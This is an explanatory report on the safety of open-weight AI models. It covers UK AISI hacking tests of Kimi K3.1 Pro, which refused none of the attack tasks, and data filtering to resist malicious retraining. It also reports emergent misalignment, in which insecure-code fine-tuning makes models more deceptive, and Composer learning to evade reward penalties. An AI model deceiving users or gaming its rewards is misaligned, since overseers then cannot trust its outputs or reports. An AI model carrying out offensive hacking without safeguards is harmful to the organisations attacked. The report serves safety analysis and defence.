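Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated company networks. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, the comparison is with a closed model from June that Anthropic offers only under restrictions. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

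| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company | Completed 3 of 10 attacks | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Harder version of the same network | Succeeded once | Came close |
| The institute's hardest network | Failed | Failed |

With so few attempts, the differences between the models could be due to chance. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company. More important for safeguards, K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not have to retrain it or trick it. A successful attack cost about $42.

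Moonshot arguably met its stated aim, since OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed the hardest network. But AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level, so the release let anyone download a model this capable for the first time.

Refusals had not protected its predecessor, K3, either. TechInformed reports that K3 attempted offensive tasks in a government evaluation despite its safeguards. The evaluators switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards for the same tests, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on.

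### Filtering before the model learns

O'Brien and colleagues tested a more thorough version of Moonshot's idea. They asked whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject in pre-training is harder to retrain for misuse. They measured knowledge of biology that could be relevant to weapons, using harmless but related questions from the public benchmark WMDP-Bio.

They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data and the others saw filtered versions. The filter worked in two stages:

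1. A program looked for documents with at least two terms from a list of keywords. More than 90% of documents passed this check and needed no further review.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

This took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that failed the first, about 8% of the pre-training text.

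It was hard to measure what the models knew because some of the benchmark's questions could be answered without knowing the subject. A program that always picked the longest of the four answers scored 46%, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

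The team then tried to retrain the filtered models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added in post-training withstood. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled the post-training safeguards, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore much less likely to undo the protection by mistake.

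A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. A post-training method called circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence held when testers both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. The results are also limited because the models were small and had no instruction tuning, and the questions tested factual recall rather than the ability to carry out a project.

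The 10,000 steps of retraining are not a large obstacle either, since they took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $100 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for Olmo 3. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They add that nobody has measured how much effort it would take to make a truly dangerous dataset.

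Filtering also seems to work better for some dangers than others. It works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Studies that filtered out toxic text had less success, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Hacking is difficult to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming, and K3.1 Pro's 81% fits that explanation.

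Only the company that pre-trains a model can filter this way. A downstream developer can choose a filtered base model or, as a pre-training partner, ask for one.

### Problems nobody has solved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas. They also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025 reported about each area.

| Area | Example of an open problem | Developers that reported on it |
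|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Limiting a harmful skill that overlaps with a useful one, such as hacking and cyber defence | 6 of 10 |
| Training that resists tampering | Making defences last beyond several hundred steps of retraining | 0 of 10 |
| Tests after tampering | Deciding which modifications to try when estimating the worst case | 1 of 10 |
| Release in stages | Keeping part of a model private without letting users reconstruct it | 0 of 10 |
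| Tracing models | Recognising a model after others have tuned, merged or compressed it | 0 of 10 |

The survey dates from October 2025, and developers may do things they do not report. Some have since released models in stages, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling 2 Small. Still, OpenAI was the only developer that reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after hostile retraining, and without such a test, a safety score applies only to the unmodified model.

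### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Losing refusals is a fairly predictable side effect of retraining. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, is more surprising. In the standard experiment, researchers train a model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Some models then also give more deceptive or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

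*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code got worse on all six benchmarks tested. Misaligned behaviour increased most on a test of deception, by 23.1 percentage points, and increased by 19.5 points on a test of truthfulness.

However, when the researchers repeated the training on a range of models, with secure code for comparison, few showed the effect consistently. They also cite another team that found no effect in Qwen3-32B after the same kind of training. Models that behaved better before the training tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60. This may be partly because a model with a high score has further to fall, but it means that a good safety score for the base model is weak evidence that the tuned model is safe.

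Developers might be able to predict some of the misbehaviour that narrow training causes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe this misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal activity before the training could predict which answers would later become misaligned. This method requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only upload training data could not use it.

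The risk to a well-meaning developer is real but hard to estimate. Few companies would train a model on deliberately insecure code, but many have old code with security flaws. A faulty reward can also teach a model bad behavior, as Cursor found when Composer learned to evade penalties. Nobody has shown that such everyday mistakes cause broad misalignment in a commercial model, but a company that tests only the skill it trained would not notice if they did.

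### What to check in an adapted model

The most useful check is to run the same safety tests on the base model and the adapted one, in the harness that customers will use. The tests should cover requests the model ought to refuse, honesty, harmless requests that look dangerous, and subjects far from the training task. An agent needs tests with its real tools, because a model that gives safe answers in conversation may still take a harmful action.

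The number of tests matters. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent request, the chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 tests and a 1% rate of misbehaviour, that chance is about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a model gives no bad answers in 300 tests, a failure rate above 1% is unlikely, but a product that handles a million similar requests a day could still produce thousands of bad answers daily. Developers should monitor the model after launch and keep an earlier version ready to restore. A developer that plans to publish its adapted weights should also test how easily someone else could retrain them for harmful uses.

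### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that trained it. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model that the Act classes as a systemic risk.

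Cursor would clearly qualify with Composer 2 if it offers the model in the EU. Cursor says it used about three times the computation of the base model, which is nine times the one-third threshold. Thomson Reuters probably would not qualify, because its continued pre-training covered 200 billion tokens, which would be 1% of the original pre-training if Alibaba trained the base model on 20 trillion.

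A company that passes the threshold is responsible for its modification and must, for example, document the new training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk. A company below the threshold has no such duties for the model, but it can still have duties for the product. If it turns a general model into a system for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of that system, however little training it did.

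The amount of computation used in retraining is a poor guide to whether a model's safeguards have been lost. The longest retraining in *Deep Ignorance* was roughly 600 times below the threshold, using about 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, and post-training safeguards failed after much less retraining than that. The company most likely to weaken a safeguard by accident therefore often has no duty under these rules to test for it, so its customers may have to require the tests by contract.

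### Evidence of harm so far

The clearest harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues cite investigations that found modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. No central operator could block the requests, and the developers cannot recall copies of the models.

For language models, there is more evidence of preparation for misuse than of actual harm. People have published thousands of versions tuned to remove safeguards, and researchers have found some tuned for malicious tasks. Such versions of Amazon's Ergo appeared within days of its release. But a person may download an unrestricted model for fiction, research or curiosity, and a criminal without one might get similar help by tricking a closed model. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models.

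The lack of recorded attacks is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't see what a model does on a private machine the way a company can see suspicious requests on its own servers. Past experience is also weak evidence about K3.1 Pro, which had been downloadable for only about a month when AISI published its tests.

### The case for releasing weights

Moonshot argues that open models improve security because more organisations can inspect and repair their software, including old systems that get little attention. The $42 attack also supports this argument, since a hospital or small company could test its own network at that price. Such organisations may have no access to a restricted model like Mythos 5. But defenders benefit only if they find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and organisations that neglect their old systems may be slow to do so.

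Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Martin quotes, expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Governments may try to lengthen the delay. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that search for vulnerabilities. If the final rules treat published weights as exports, Moonshot might have to remove much more than it did from K3.1 Pro.

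Open weights also make safety research possible outside the large laboratories. O'Brien and colleagues needed full control of the models to compare safeguards before and after retraining. Downstream developers can use the same control to correct a base model, as Thomson Reuters and its partners did when they made Qwen more politically neutral.

### A vendor's control as a risk to customers

The powers that let the owner of a closed model prevent misuse also let it change or stop a service that honest customers rely on. Sometimes a government makes that decision. Martin reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. On 8 December, Anthropic itself announced that it would ban all customers from using Claude to develop ways of breaking encryption. There are good security reasons for this rule, but it also affects people who test encryption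 to strengthen it.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made this kind of control a legal question. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

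The courts have not settled the matter. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Open weights would have removed the risk the Pentagon described, because it could have run a fixed copy of the model on its own machines that no vendor could alter or switch off. But the vendor would have had no technical way to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to, only a licence it would have to enforce in court. A private licence to the weights would divide control in much the same way. Customers who want a model that nobody else can change have to accept that other people, including some they would not trust, can have one too.
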